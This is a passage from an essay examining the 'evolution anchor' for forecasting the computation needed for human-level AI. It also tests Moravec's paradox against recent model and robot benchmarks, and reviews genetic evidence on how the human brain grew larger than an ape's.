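Cotra's estimate is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but this is partly a coincidence, because two differences between the estimates roughly cancel. A well-studied species of nematode has about 300 neurons. If that is typical of nematodes, Cotra counted about 30 times fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom did, but allowed about 30 FLOPS per neuron instead of one. If Shulman and Bostrom had used the simple neuron model that takes 1,000 FLOPS per neuron, their total would be 3 × 10<sup>44</sup>.

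### Counting energy or atoms

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe another estimate of evolution's computation, made by Ege Erdil. He started with the energy Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year, and Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He then greatly reduced the result, because living things use far more energy than this minimum and most sunlight never powers any computation. His total for a billion years was 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP.

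Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human body, since few things on Earth are likely to turn energy into computation as efficiently. This gave them an upper bound of about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

A rough check suggests this bound is uncertain. A human body uses about 100 watts, and if its brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS, the body gets 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would supply 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> FLOP, two million times the bound. The bound therefore holds only if no more than about one part in two million of the sunlight powered anything like a brain. That could be right, because plants capture roughly a thousandth of the sunlight and nervous systems use very little of what plants capture. But the method still requires an estimate of the share that powered nervous systems,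 so it doesn't avoid the difficulty of counting nervous tissue. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that the approach might be fundamentally flawed.

Other estimates count much more than brains. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects that evolution worked on whole organisms in their surroundings. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the paper allows one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. The total is 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP, and Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per second is far too little for an atom. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) counts events inside cells. It estimates 10<sup>48</sup> copying operations over three billion years, or about 10<sup>50</sup> operations including the production of RNA and proteins. These are chemical events, and nobody knows how many FLOP each would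 take to simulate.

| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Sunlight, converted at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> (intended as an upper bound) |
| Nematode-like animals | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| All neurons, with the cheapest models | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Sunlight, starting from the physical minimum | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| All neurons, with the most detailed models | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |
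| Atoms in living things and their surroundings | 10<sup>60</sup> |

The totals differ mainly because people disagree about which parts of nature a computer would have to reproduce, and in how much detail. Measuring the number of worms or the strength of sunlight more accurately would therefore do little to narrow this range.

### The cost of an environment

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objects that Cotra's estimate covers neurons but not the world they respond to. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees, smells and touches, so a computer would have to simulate the animal's surroundings too. A program that learns the board game Go also needs a simulated board, which takes very little computation. Simulating a planet with weather, plants and predators could take more computation than simulating all the brains on it.

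Sempere does not know how detailed the world would have to be. At the low end, he estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOPS. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running it for a billion years would take about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10<sup>41</sup>, although a single Minecraft world is too small to hold 10<sup>21</sup> worms.

A reply in the comments on Sempere's essay argues that simulating a whole planet may still be feasible. The simulated brains take 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPS, so using another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to simulate their surroundings would raise the total by only 40%. Spread over the Earth's surface, the extra computation would provide about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOPS for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, which is more than Minecraft needs.

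The reply is convincing for large animals, which could share a detailed landscape. But each worm would get only about 4,000 FLOPS to simulate its surroundings. If every worm needed as much as a modest graphics card provides, about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOPS, the total would rise to 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP. The squares also can't be simulated separately, because animals, air and water move between them.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to answer Sempere's question but gave up after about 20 hours. They could not decide how small the world could be, how much detail it needed or which periods of history to leave out. They also noticed that any such choice defeats the purpose of the anchor, because an estimate for a smaller, simpler world depends on a guess about how much computation would have been enough for evolution rather than on how much it used.

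Building robots and letting them compete in the real world would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment, but the robots would have to operate in real time. Shulman and Bostrom think repeating the important steps of evolution that way might take millions of years.

### If Earth was lucky

The anchor also assumes that Earth's history is typical. If intelligence evolves on very few planets, we would still find ourselves on one of them, and a rerun of Earth's history would probably not produce it again.

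How much computation this adds depends on the kind of luck. Suppose that one planet in 10<sup>20</sup> completes six hard steps before it becomes uninhabitable. Simulating 10<sup>20</sup> planets side by side would raise the computation required from 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>61</sup> FLOP. One longer run would require much less, because the chance of completing six hard steps grows with roughly the sixth power of the time available, and a simulated planet stays habitable for as long as the computer runs. A run about 2,000 times as long would have about 10<sup>20</sup> times the chance of success and would take 2 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP. This is only approximate, because the sixth-power rule fails once success becomes likely.

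Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil used similar assumptions to conclude that luck should raise the estimate by a factor of at most a million. He also gave a reason why luck might not raise it at all. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the last ten million years, and hard steps are typically hundreds of millions of years apart, the last hard step probably came before those abilities evolved. Engineers might then be able to skip all the hard steps. This assumes that the change from ape to human was not itself a hard step, but the pessimists suspect it was.

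One participant in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor?* suggested that evolution might just as easily have been unlucky on Earth, in which case the estimate should become less certain but not higher. Another answered that we see no sign of other civilisations, which is easier to explain if Earth was lucky at least once.

A longer run would not help with bad luck at a "try-once" step, such as the evolution of an unsuitable first nervous system. Engineers would have to notice the problem and start again.

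### What the computation was for

The objections about environment and luck would raise the estimate, but most evolutionary computation did nothing to produce human intelligence, which is a reason to lower it. Nearly all of Cotra's total comes from animals like worms. Before farming, there were fewer than 10<sup>7</sup> people at any time. If each brain performed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS, all human brains over our species' 300,000 years performed at most about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total.

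That doesn't make 10<sup>35</sup> a better estimate of the search. Humans started with a nervous system that selection had been improving for hundreds of millions of years, mostly in small animals. But only some of those animals were our ancestors, and much of the selection among them was for traits such as disease resistance. Nobody knows what fraction of the total mattered.

Engineers could also test each candidate with less computation. An animal spends most of its life eating, resting and looking for food, and these activities provide little evidence of how well it can reason. Shulman and Bostrom think a good test could take far fewer operations than simulating the animal's brain for its whole life.

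They guess that the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would reduce Cotra's figure to 10<sup>36</sup>, 10<sup>31</sup> or 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. A good graphics card can perform 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in less than half an hour. No known method comes close to evolving a human-level mind in that time, but the anchor does not rule out an undiscovered method that needs little computation.

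### Comparison with actual training runs

Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. In Cotra's calculation, the world's nematode-like animals performed that much computation in about two seconds. Two seconds of worm evolution could not have produced anything as capable as GPT-4, so ability does not depend only on the amount of computation used.

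Ahuja and Schmidt give this as a reason to doubt the whole framework. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because GPT-4 learned from human writing and worms had nothing like it. But it still shows that the amount of computation is a poor guide to the result when methods and materials are so different.

In September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Cotra's figure of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is 200 trillion times as large. Developers have probably trained larger models since then. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the computation in the largest runs has recently grown 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by September 2026 and would take about another 25 years to reach 10<sup>41</sup>. Spending on computers could hardly keep growing so fast for so long.

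Training runs have already passed the lowest of Cotra's anchors, however. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, cites her estimate that a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the first 30 years of life. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much without producing human-level intelligence. So with the methods of the time, a human lifetime of computation was not enough, though it is enough for a child, who starts with a brain that evolution designed. Cotra's estimates between her lowest and highest anchors ran from about 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP, based on how much training a neural network with roughly the computing power of a brain might need.

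### What went wrong with the forecast

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and combined it with the others. She then estimated when developers could afford that much computation, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast on his site, Astral Codex Ten, in February 2026. By then, most estimates he knew of fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

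Alexander found that the worst error was in how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had expected a given amount of computation to become about 30% more useful each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, had expected total progress from computers and algorithms together to be about 3.6-fold a year, but it was 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

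Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network, with about 44 times less computation. She assumed slower progress than the study's rate of nearly 70% a year because researchers had been working directly on that narrow task. Alexander cites later research showing that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had studied this part of the model least. When John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's version, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

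The evolution anchor had little to do with either the error or the correction. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them and keeping only an estimate based on the human brain would hardly have changed the forecast. He puts the evolution anchor at 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP instead of Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup>.

A published reply to Alexander treats that cancelling out as a warning sign. If an economist's forecast for next year included both the end of the world and a visit from rich aliens, nobody would trust the middle of the range just because the extremes cancelled out. The reply argues that the computation inside individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that including it should have made readers doubt the other anchors too.

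The reply also disputes Alexander's view that AI has progressed without a major change of method. Since about 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Cotra's model counted only the computation used in training, so it left this out. Alexander considers the change modest, but the reply argues that it is the kind of shift that Yudkowsky, an early critic of the forecast, had said would undermine the forecast.

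The reply goes too far about the worms. Anyone who proposes to rerun all of evolution has to include them, because selection among small, simple animals came first. But the reply is right that the number of worms doesn't indicate how difficult human-level intelligence was to produce. If the oceans had held a hundred times as many worms, the anchor would have been nearly a hundred times higher, and the human brain might have been exactly the same.

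### Enough computation and necessary computation

Forecasters have used the evolution anchor to support two different claims. Sempere accepts that someone who used as much computation as evolution did would have a high chance of producing human-level intelligence, if the count includes all of evolution's computation. Cotra, whom he quotes, hypothesizes that the computation needed will "resemble" what evolution used, because our methods should be about as efficient as natural selection.

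Sempere's claim about how much computation would be enough holds only under several assumptions. The simulated environment must reward the right abilities, the neuron models must keep whatever makes real neurons useful, and the search must be able to reach designs that work. The evolution of intelligence on Earth must also not have depended on too much luck. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an objection by Jennifer Lin that evolution explored a far wider range of brain designs than the neural networks of 2020 cover. If no network of that kind could match a brain, training one with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would not be enough.

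Even if all these assumptions hold, the anchor doesn't show that so much computation is necessary. Someone who wanders 100 kilometres through a forest before finding a village has shown that a 100-kilometre walk can reach it, but the village may be only two kilometres from the starting point. In Cotra's own model, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, better algorithms can reduce the evolution figure to as little as 0.001% of its 2020 level, or 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP.

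*GATE* gives an example from machine learning of how far actual computation might exceed what is necessary. Training one leading image-recognition network took 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A theoretical argument about the smallest network that could fit the same data suggests that about 10<sup>11</sup> might be enough, ten orders of magnitude less. Nobody has trained such a network, and *GATE* treats the possible savings as extremely uncertain. But if engineers can't tell within ten orders of magnitude how much computation their own system needed, they can't use the gap of 14 orders between Cotra's figure and actual training runs to judge how far they are from human-level AI.

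## What does it show that machines already outdo animals at many tasks?

Engineers might also estimate how hard an ability is to build from how long it took to evolve, rather than from how much computation evolution used. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while language and mathematics are recent. If the abilities that took longest to evolve are the hardest to build, sight and movement should be hard to engineer and reasoning should be easy. Roboticists made this kind of argument in the 1980s and 1990s, and we can now compare their expectations with what machines have learned to do.

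### The order that evolution suggested

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out the argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). By his dates, vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, but people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. He argued that evolution had spent "hardly any time on language and reasoning", as course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put it, and concluded that both are fairly simple once a creature can perceive its surroundings and react to them. Brooks therefore advised researchers to start with complete but simple robots, roughly at the level of insects, and work upwards.

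Moravec made a similar observation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a critical essay from AI as Normal Technology, quotes his explanation that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience, while deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, mathematics seems hard to us only because we have not yet mastered it.

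Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, turned the idea into a forecast. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's about 200 million years later. By his reckoning, robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years, ten million times as fast. If evolutionary time roughly measures engineering difficulty, the remaining 350 million years of our ancestry would take robots about another 35. He expected them to pass through four stages:

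| Stage | Computing power (million instructions per second) | Forecast date | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 10,000 | 2020 | Almost any simple chore, given a program for it |
| Mouse | 300,000 | About 2033 | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 10 million | About 2043 | Rehearsing actions in a mental simulation |
| Human | 300 million | About 2053 | Abstraction and generalisation |

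The evolutionary calculation gives a date of about 2038 for the human stage, 15 years earlier than the table, so even Moravec did not rely on it alone. He had based his earlier dates mostly on computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in 1974 that an Apollo-scale project could assemble enough computing power for human-level intelligence in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to have that much power by 2020 or 2030.

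Brooks's argument and Moravec's paradox can lead to opposite forecasts, although they sound alike. If reasoning is easy in itself, as the paradox suggests, machines should reason well long before they can walk and see well. On Brooks's view, reasoning is easy only for something that can already perceive and act, so it should come last, as in Moravec's table. Moravec gave some support to both ideas, since he also wrote that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it.

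### Mathematics before housework

Computing power has grown roughly as Moravec predicted. In the 1990s he predicted that by about 2030 a $1,000 computer would perform 100 trillion instructions per second, his estimate for a human brain. A graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 could already do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, although these are not quite equivalent to Moravec's instructions.

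Machines did not gain these abilities in the order he gave. In 2020 no robot could do nearly every simple chore, and within a few years AI systems were solving abstract problems that most people cannot solve.

In late March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal and work out a plan. Two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what information the model has available.

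Progress in mathematics was about as fast. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier too easy to be useful.

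No animal can attempt either test. In Moravec's scheme, machines gain such abilities in the last stage, after they have the minds of lizards, mice and monkeys. His forecast was about robots rather than language models, but his reason for the order was general. He thought that the symbols in a reasoning program mean nothing until a person interprets them, and that a robot's simulation of the physical world would eventually give them meaning. GPT-6 Astra can solve research problems without first having done what a lizard does, so machines do not have to acquire these abilities in the order that Moravec described.

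### Tests from the animal laboratory

Animals can't do any mathematics beyond judging quantities, so it is easy for machines to outdo them at it. To compare the two on tasks that animals do well, researchers have turned laboratory tests of animals into computer games.

Animal-AI is a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and coloured balls that stand for food. The player controls a small sphere and sees the arena from the sphere's position. The 300 tasks copy experiments with animals. Some require only moving towards food, while others require remembering where the food disappeared or pushing a block to reach it. In a 2019 competition, developers could train their programs in the arena but could not see the tasks in advance.

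*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares 30 programs from that competition with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks. The children earned 61% of the possible points on average and the programs 34%. The two groups did about equally well at fetching visible food and choosing the better of two rewards. The children did significantly better at everything else, although both groups were poor at using tools. Giving the floor and walls unusual colours made the programs much worse at reaching food. The scores are not perfectly comparable, because the children had twice as long for each task to allow for slower reactions and the quality of home screens.

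Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that can also interpret images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model tried every task three times. The models completed some of the simplest tasks but rarely the harder ones, and the children clearly outperformed them overall. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

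The controls probably lowered the models' scores. A model had to write a short command such as "turn 180 degrees" and saw only one picture after the turn was complete, so it could turn past the food without seeing it. It could also give at most 30 sets of commands per task. Mecattaf and colleagues often saw a model almost line up with the food and then narrowly miss. The models date from mid-2024, and given how far scores on ARC-AGI-3 moved in six months, their results are weak evidence of what the best models could do in the arena now.

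No animals took part in either experiment, so they show only that these programs did worse than children at games based on animal tests. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), a more recent benchmark, compares models with estimates for rodents. It presents nine classic rodent experiments as maps made of text characters. The model can move forward, turn or stay still, and must work out what to do from rewards alone. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves.

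Results differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In the radial arm maze, an animal has to collect food from four of eight arms without going back to one it has already emptied. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with about 70% for rodents. But in the shuttle box, where a signal warns the animal to change compartments before a shock, most of the leading models succeeded in only 10–40% of trials, compared with about 70% for rats and 100% for a very simple learning program.

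The models' lead over rodents is uncertain. Rodents were not tested on the text version. Bugaud estimated their figures from published learning curves, and he describes these estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points. The text map of one maze also marks the escape platform, which a swimming mouse cannot see. The leading models' training data may also have included descriptions of these famous experiments.

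The scoring also favours the models. Bugaud tested each leading model with three ways of drawing the maze, usually with ten trials of each, and counted only the best of the three scores. If a model's true success rate were 80% with every drawing, its best score would average about 90% by luck. Using only the map seen from above lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, about level with the rodents.

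Models do worse on tasks that depend on sight. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* concluded that it had not yet emerged, because the models tested performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition, though those models are now old. *Theory of Space* (2026) had GPT-5.2 explore unfamiliar simulated rooms and describe their layout. The model's maps were noticeably better when it received text descriptions than when it received pictures.

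In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 88% on a broad set of spatial tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 61%. The gap was widest for understanding spatial relations, where people scored 86% and the model 44%. The model trailed people by 23 points in perception and 21 in reasoning. This doesn't neatly fit Moravec's paradox, which would predict the largest gap in perception and the smallest in reasoning.

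### Robots in the physical world

Robots have caught up with people in some physical skills. A four-legged robot called ANYmal hiked up Etzel, a mountain near Zurich, in 31 minutes without falling, four minutes less than the estimated time for human hikers (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the critical essay on Moravec's paradox, considers self-driving cars already much safer than human drivers. Driving through a city takes the kind of perception and navigation that Moravec's paradox would have led people to expect machines to master last.

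Robots have also become better at handling objects. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reports that its robot can go through a self-closing door, which is difficult because the robot has to hold the door open while moving. The robot learned to turn a sock inside out from about eight hours of data. It could not hang up an inside-out dress shirt, which the company attributes to a gripper too wide to fit into the sleeve. An engineer can fix that without any progress in artificial intelligence.

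These demonstrations come from the company itself and do not show how often its robots fail. Moravec, who founded a company to build self-driving carts, found that customers would reject a robot that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot. They wanted about six months without trouble. A mouse that made one serious mistake a month would not live long, so a robot that handles a sock successfully for an afternoon has taken only a first step toward an animal's reliability.

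ANYmal walks, Swift races and the sock-turning robot handles laundry, but a mouse finds its own food, climbs, digs, builds a nest and avoids cats with the same brain. Animals' remaining advantage may therefore lie more in how many things one animal can do, and how reliably, than in any single skill.

### Has anyone tested Moravec's paradox?

Narayanan argues that nobody has tested whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines. Instead, researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and nobody finds them worth mentioning. Many others, such as predicting share prices or hit songs, are hard for both, and serious researchers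 tend to avoid them.

Moravec's paradox can seem more common than it is if researchers mostly discuss the tasks that fit it. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 800 are either easy for both people and machines or hard for both, and 200 are easy for one and hard for the other. Difficulty for people would then be a good guide to difficulty for machines. But if researchers discussed all 200 exceptions and only 40 of the other tasks, 83% of the tasks they discussed would fit the paradox.

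*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes a related charge in its title, that the paradox comes from judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *The Kamprad test*, an editorial in The Economist, illustrates the danger by drawing a broad conclusion from one example that cannot support it. Two robots took more than 20 minutes to put together an IKEA chair that a person could assemble in a fraction of the time, and the editorial concludes that it is "a fundamental truth" that dexterity takes more computation than the board game Go.

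Moravec's paradox has also failed as a forecast. People used to cite computer vision as easy for us and hard for machines. Then in about 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas needed in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. Vision had seemed hard for so long largely because the right hardware was missing, and nobody could have predicted when it would arrive from how long animals had spent evolving eyes.

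The oldest abilities are also not always the hardest to build. Mery and Kawecki's experiments showed that fruit flies can learn to avoid something unpleasant, so this kind of learning did not arise recently in clever mammals. Yet the simplest program in *CheeseBench* did it perfectly in the shuttle box. Detecting light is older than brains, and a cheap sensor can do it. To test the evolutionary explanation properly, researchers would have to list abilities, date the origin of each, and check whether machines acquired the older ones later. Nobody seems to have done this, and not all the examples here would fit the explanation.

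Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs of the 1970s that planned how to stack blocks, and such programs failed outside small worlds with fixed rules. Narayanan suspects that people cannot separate abstract reasoning from the common sense it depends on, and that machines do well only where they can check their answers. He wrote this in January 2026, and the results of that summer mostly fit what he says about checking, since a program can verify the answers to mathematical problems and a game has a score. Progress in law or politics, where nobody can quickly tell a good argument from a bad one, would be stronger evidence against him.

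### What machines learn from people

A natural selection optimist might take a machine that does research-level mathematics as proof that intelligence was never very hard to produce. The main objection is that language models learn from text that people wrote. Human brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and people then spent thousands of years developing numbers, proofs, and ways of explaining them. A model learns from the results of that work, so its success may show only that intelligence is easy to copy from what intelligent beings have written, not that it is easy to produce the first time.

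The objection also provides a partial defence of Brooks and Moravec. Reasoning may depend on a long history of seeing and moving, but that history could belong to the people who wrote the text a model learns from. They had handled cups and climbed stairs, and a model can learn a good deal about solid objects from their descriptions. If so, each machine need not repeat the stages of animal evolution, although something had to go through them first. This would explain why results are weaker with pictures than with text, though the difference could also reflect how much effort developers have put into each.

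The objection matters less to an engineer, because the text already exists and is a resource to use, like electricity. Someone building a machine to do mathematics has no reason to avoid mathematics books.

People depend on inherited knowledge too. Nobody works out calculus alone, and Boyd and Richerson argue that most of what makes human technology impressive has accumulated over generations. If learning from others disqualified a mind from being intelligent, it would disqualify ours. This is only a partial reply, however, because humans as a group built up that knowledge from nothing, which no group of machines has done.

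Text alone does not explain what language models can do, because a learner must also be able to use what it receives. A parrot can hear people talk for fifty years without learning algebra. Developers achieved such a learner in a few decades, while natural selection produced one in a single lineage. Models can also improve without imitating people. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that one of its models raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% by trial and error, without human solutions to copy at that stage, though it had already learned from a great deal of human writing.

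### Learning without human examples

A better answer to the objection would be a machine that became intelligent without any human examples. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in 2018, comes closest in board games. It started with the rules of chess and a neural network that chose moves at random, and improved by playing against itself. After each game, the network was trained to better predict which moves would prove good and who would win. After nine hours and about 44 million games, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 of their 1,000 games and losing six. The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

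AlphaZero shows that a machine can reach superhuman skill without human examples. In hours, it discovered much of what people had learned about chess over centuries, and a good deal that they had missed. But chess has exact rules, which AlphaZero used to look ahead, and every game ends with a clear result. It could also play as many games as needed without risk. Few real-world problems have all these advantages. AlphaZero also needed a separately trained network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go or find food in a maze.

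ANYmal and Swift learned mainly by trial and error in simulations, without copying how animals or people move. They are better evidence than AlphaZero that this approach can work in the physical world. But their designers chose the task, built the simulation and decided what to reward, which evolution does for animals.

The animal tests provide some evidence about broader abilities. Most of the programs in the 2019 Animal-AI competition had learned by trial and error, with some help from their designers. The winner's designers, for example, rewarded it for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps. These programs were poor at almost everything beyond walking up to food. In *CheeseBench*, the simple learning program that was perfect in the shuttle box scored 0% in the mazes. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested whether two other programs that learned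 by trial and error could keep track of objects that went out of sight. Children did well throughout, but the programs' results were mixed.

It is too early to conclude from these failures that even the abilities of a mouse are hard to produce without human help. The programs were small and used far less computation than a leading language model, and the Animal-AI arena offers much less to learn from than a forest. Developers have had little reason to try harder, since human text is easy to get and works so well. People can build machines with some of our most advanced abilities by drawing on human culture, but we have hardly any evidence of how hard it would be to do this without that culture, as natural selection had to.

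## Does the short step from ape to human mean a short step for machines?

Natural selection took more than 500 million years to get from the first nervous systems to apes. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago, and our line has since developed language, writing and science. This last step took about 1% as long. Some writers on AI infer that it needed little new design, and that a machine with the abilities of an ape would need only a little more work to match a person.

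The inference assumes that few genetic changes separate an ape's mind from ours, and that people could quickly make equivalent changes to a machine. The second assumption could be false even if the first is true.

### A larger primate brain

A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 millilitres, and the earliest known members of our line had brains about that size or slightly smaller. Modern human brains average about 1,350 millilitres, so brain volume has roughly tripled. But volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons, because neurons differ in size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples.

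Neuron counts make the human brain look ordinary for a primate. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has the mass we would expect from its number of neurons, and a typical proportion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. It stands out only in its total of about 86 billion neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* notes is roughly three times the number in gorillas and orangutans. A shortage of energy may stop other apes from supporting more neurons, and our ancestors may have overcome this limit.

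Primates also fit more neurons into the same volume than other mammals, so they can gain neurons without an impossibly large head. Our ancestors had this advantage long before they separated from chimpanzees. The step from ape to human may have been short partly because a harder step, packing neurons densely, had already happened in earlier primates.

The total number of neurons in a brain cannot by itself explain human intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That left about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, whereas the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. Brain size relative to body size also fails to explain human intelligence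 by itself. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that this measure ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the wrong order.

### Genes that only humans have

The neurons of the cortex come from progenitor cells, which divide before birth. If these cells divide more times before turning into neurons, the cortex ends up with more neurons. In *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes* (2018), Florio, Heide and colleagues searched existing data on gene activity in human fetuses and found 15 genes that exist only in humans and are especially active in progenitor cells.

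Most of the human-specific genes linked to brain growth began as incomplete copies of older genes, according to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*. The shortened copy makes a protein that does something new or interferes with the original. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) switched on one of the best studied of these genes, ARHGAP11B, in developing ferret brains (*Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*). The ferrets had more of a type of progenitor cell that seems important for large brains, produced neurons for longer, and had more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex.

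*Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* describes similar experiments on other animals. In fetal marmosets, which are small monkeys, the gene produced a larger and more folded cortex. Mice with the gene kept a larger cortex into adulthood and did better on cognitive tests. The marmoset experiment could not show whether the monkeys would have been more intelligent, because only fetuses were studied.

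NOTCH2NL, a small family of genes, delays the point at which progenitor cells turn into neurons. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* reports that when researchers deleted NOTCH2NL from human organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, the progenitors turned into neurons too early and the organoids stayed smaller. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* adds that people who lack some copies of these genes can have unusually small heads, and people with extra copies can have unusually large ones.

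Some of these genes work best together. In *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids. NOTCH2NLB increased the number of early progenitors, while NBPF14 made more of their offspring become later progenitors, the type that increased in Kalebic and colleagues' ferrets. With both genes active, the later progenitors multiplied without depleting the early ones.

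These experiments show that a few small genetic changes can make a much larger cortex, but not that those changes are enough for human-level intelligence, which mice given ARHGAP11B don't gain. Extra copies of NOTCH2NL aren't even unique to the human line, because the genes probably multiplied separately in chimpanzees and gorillas.

### Why size is not enough

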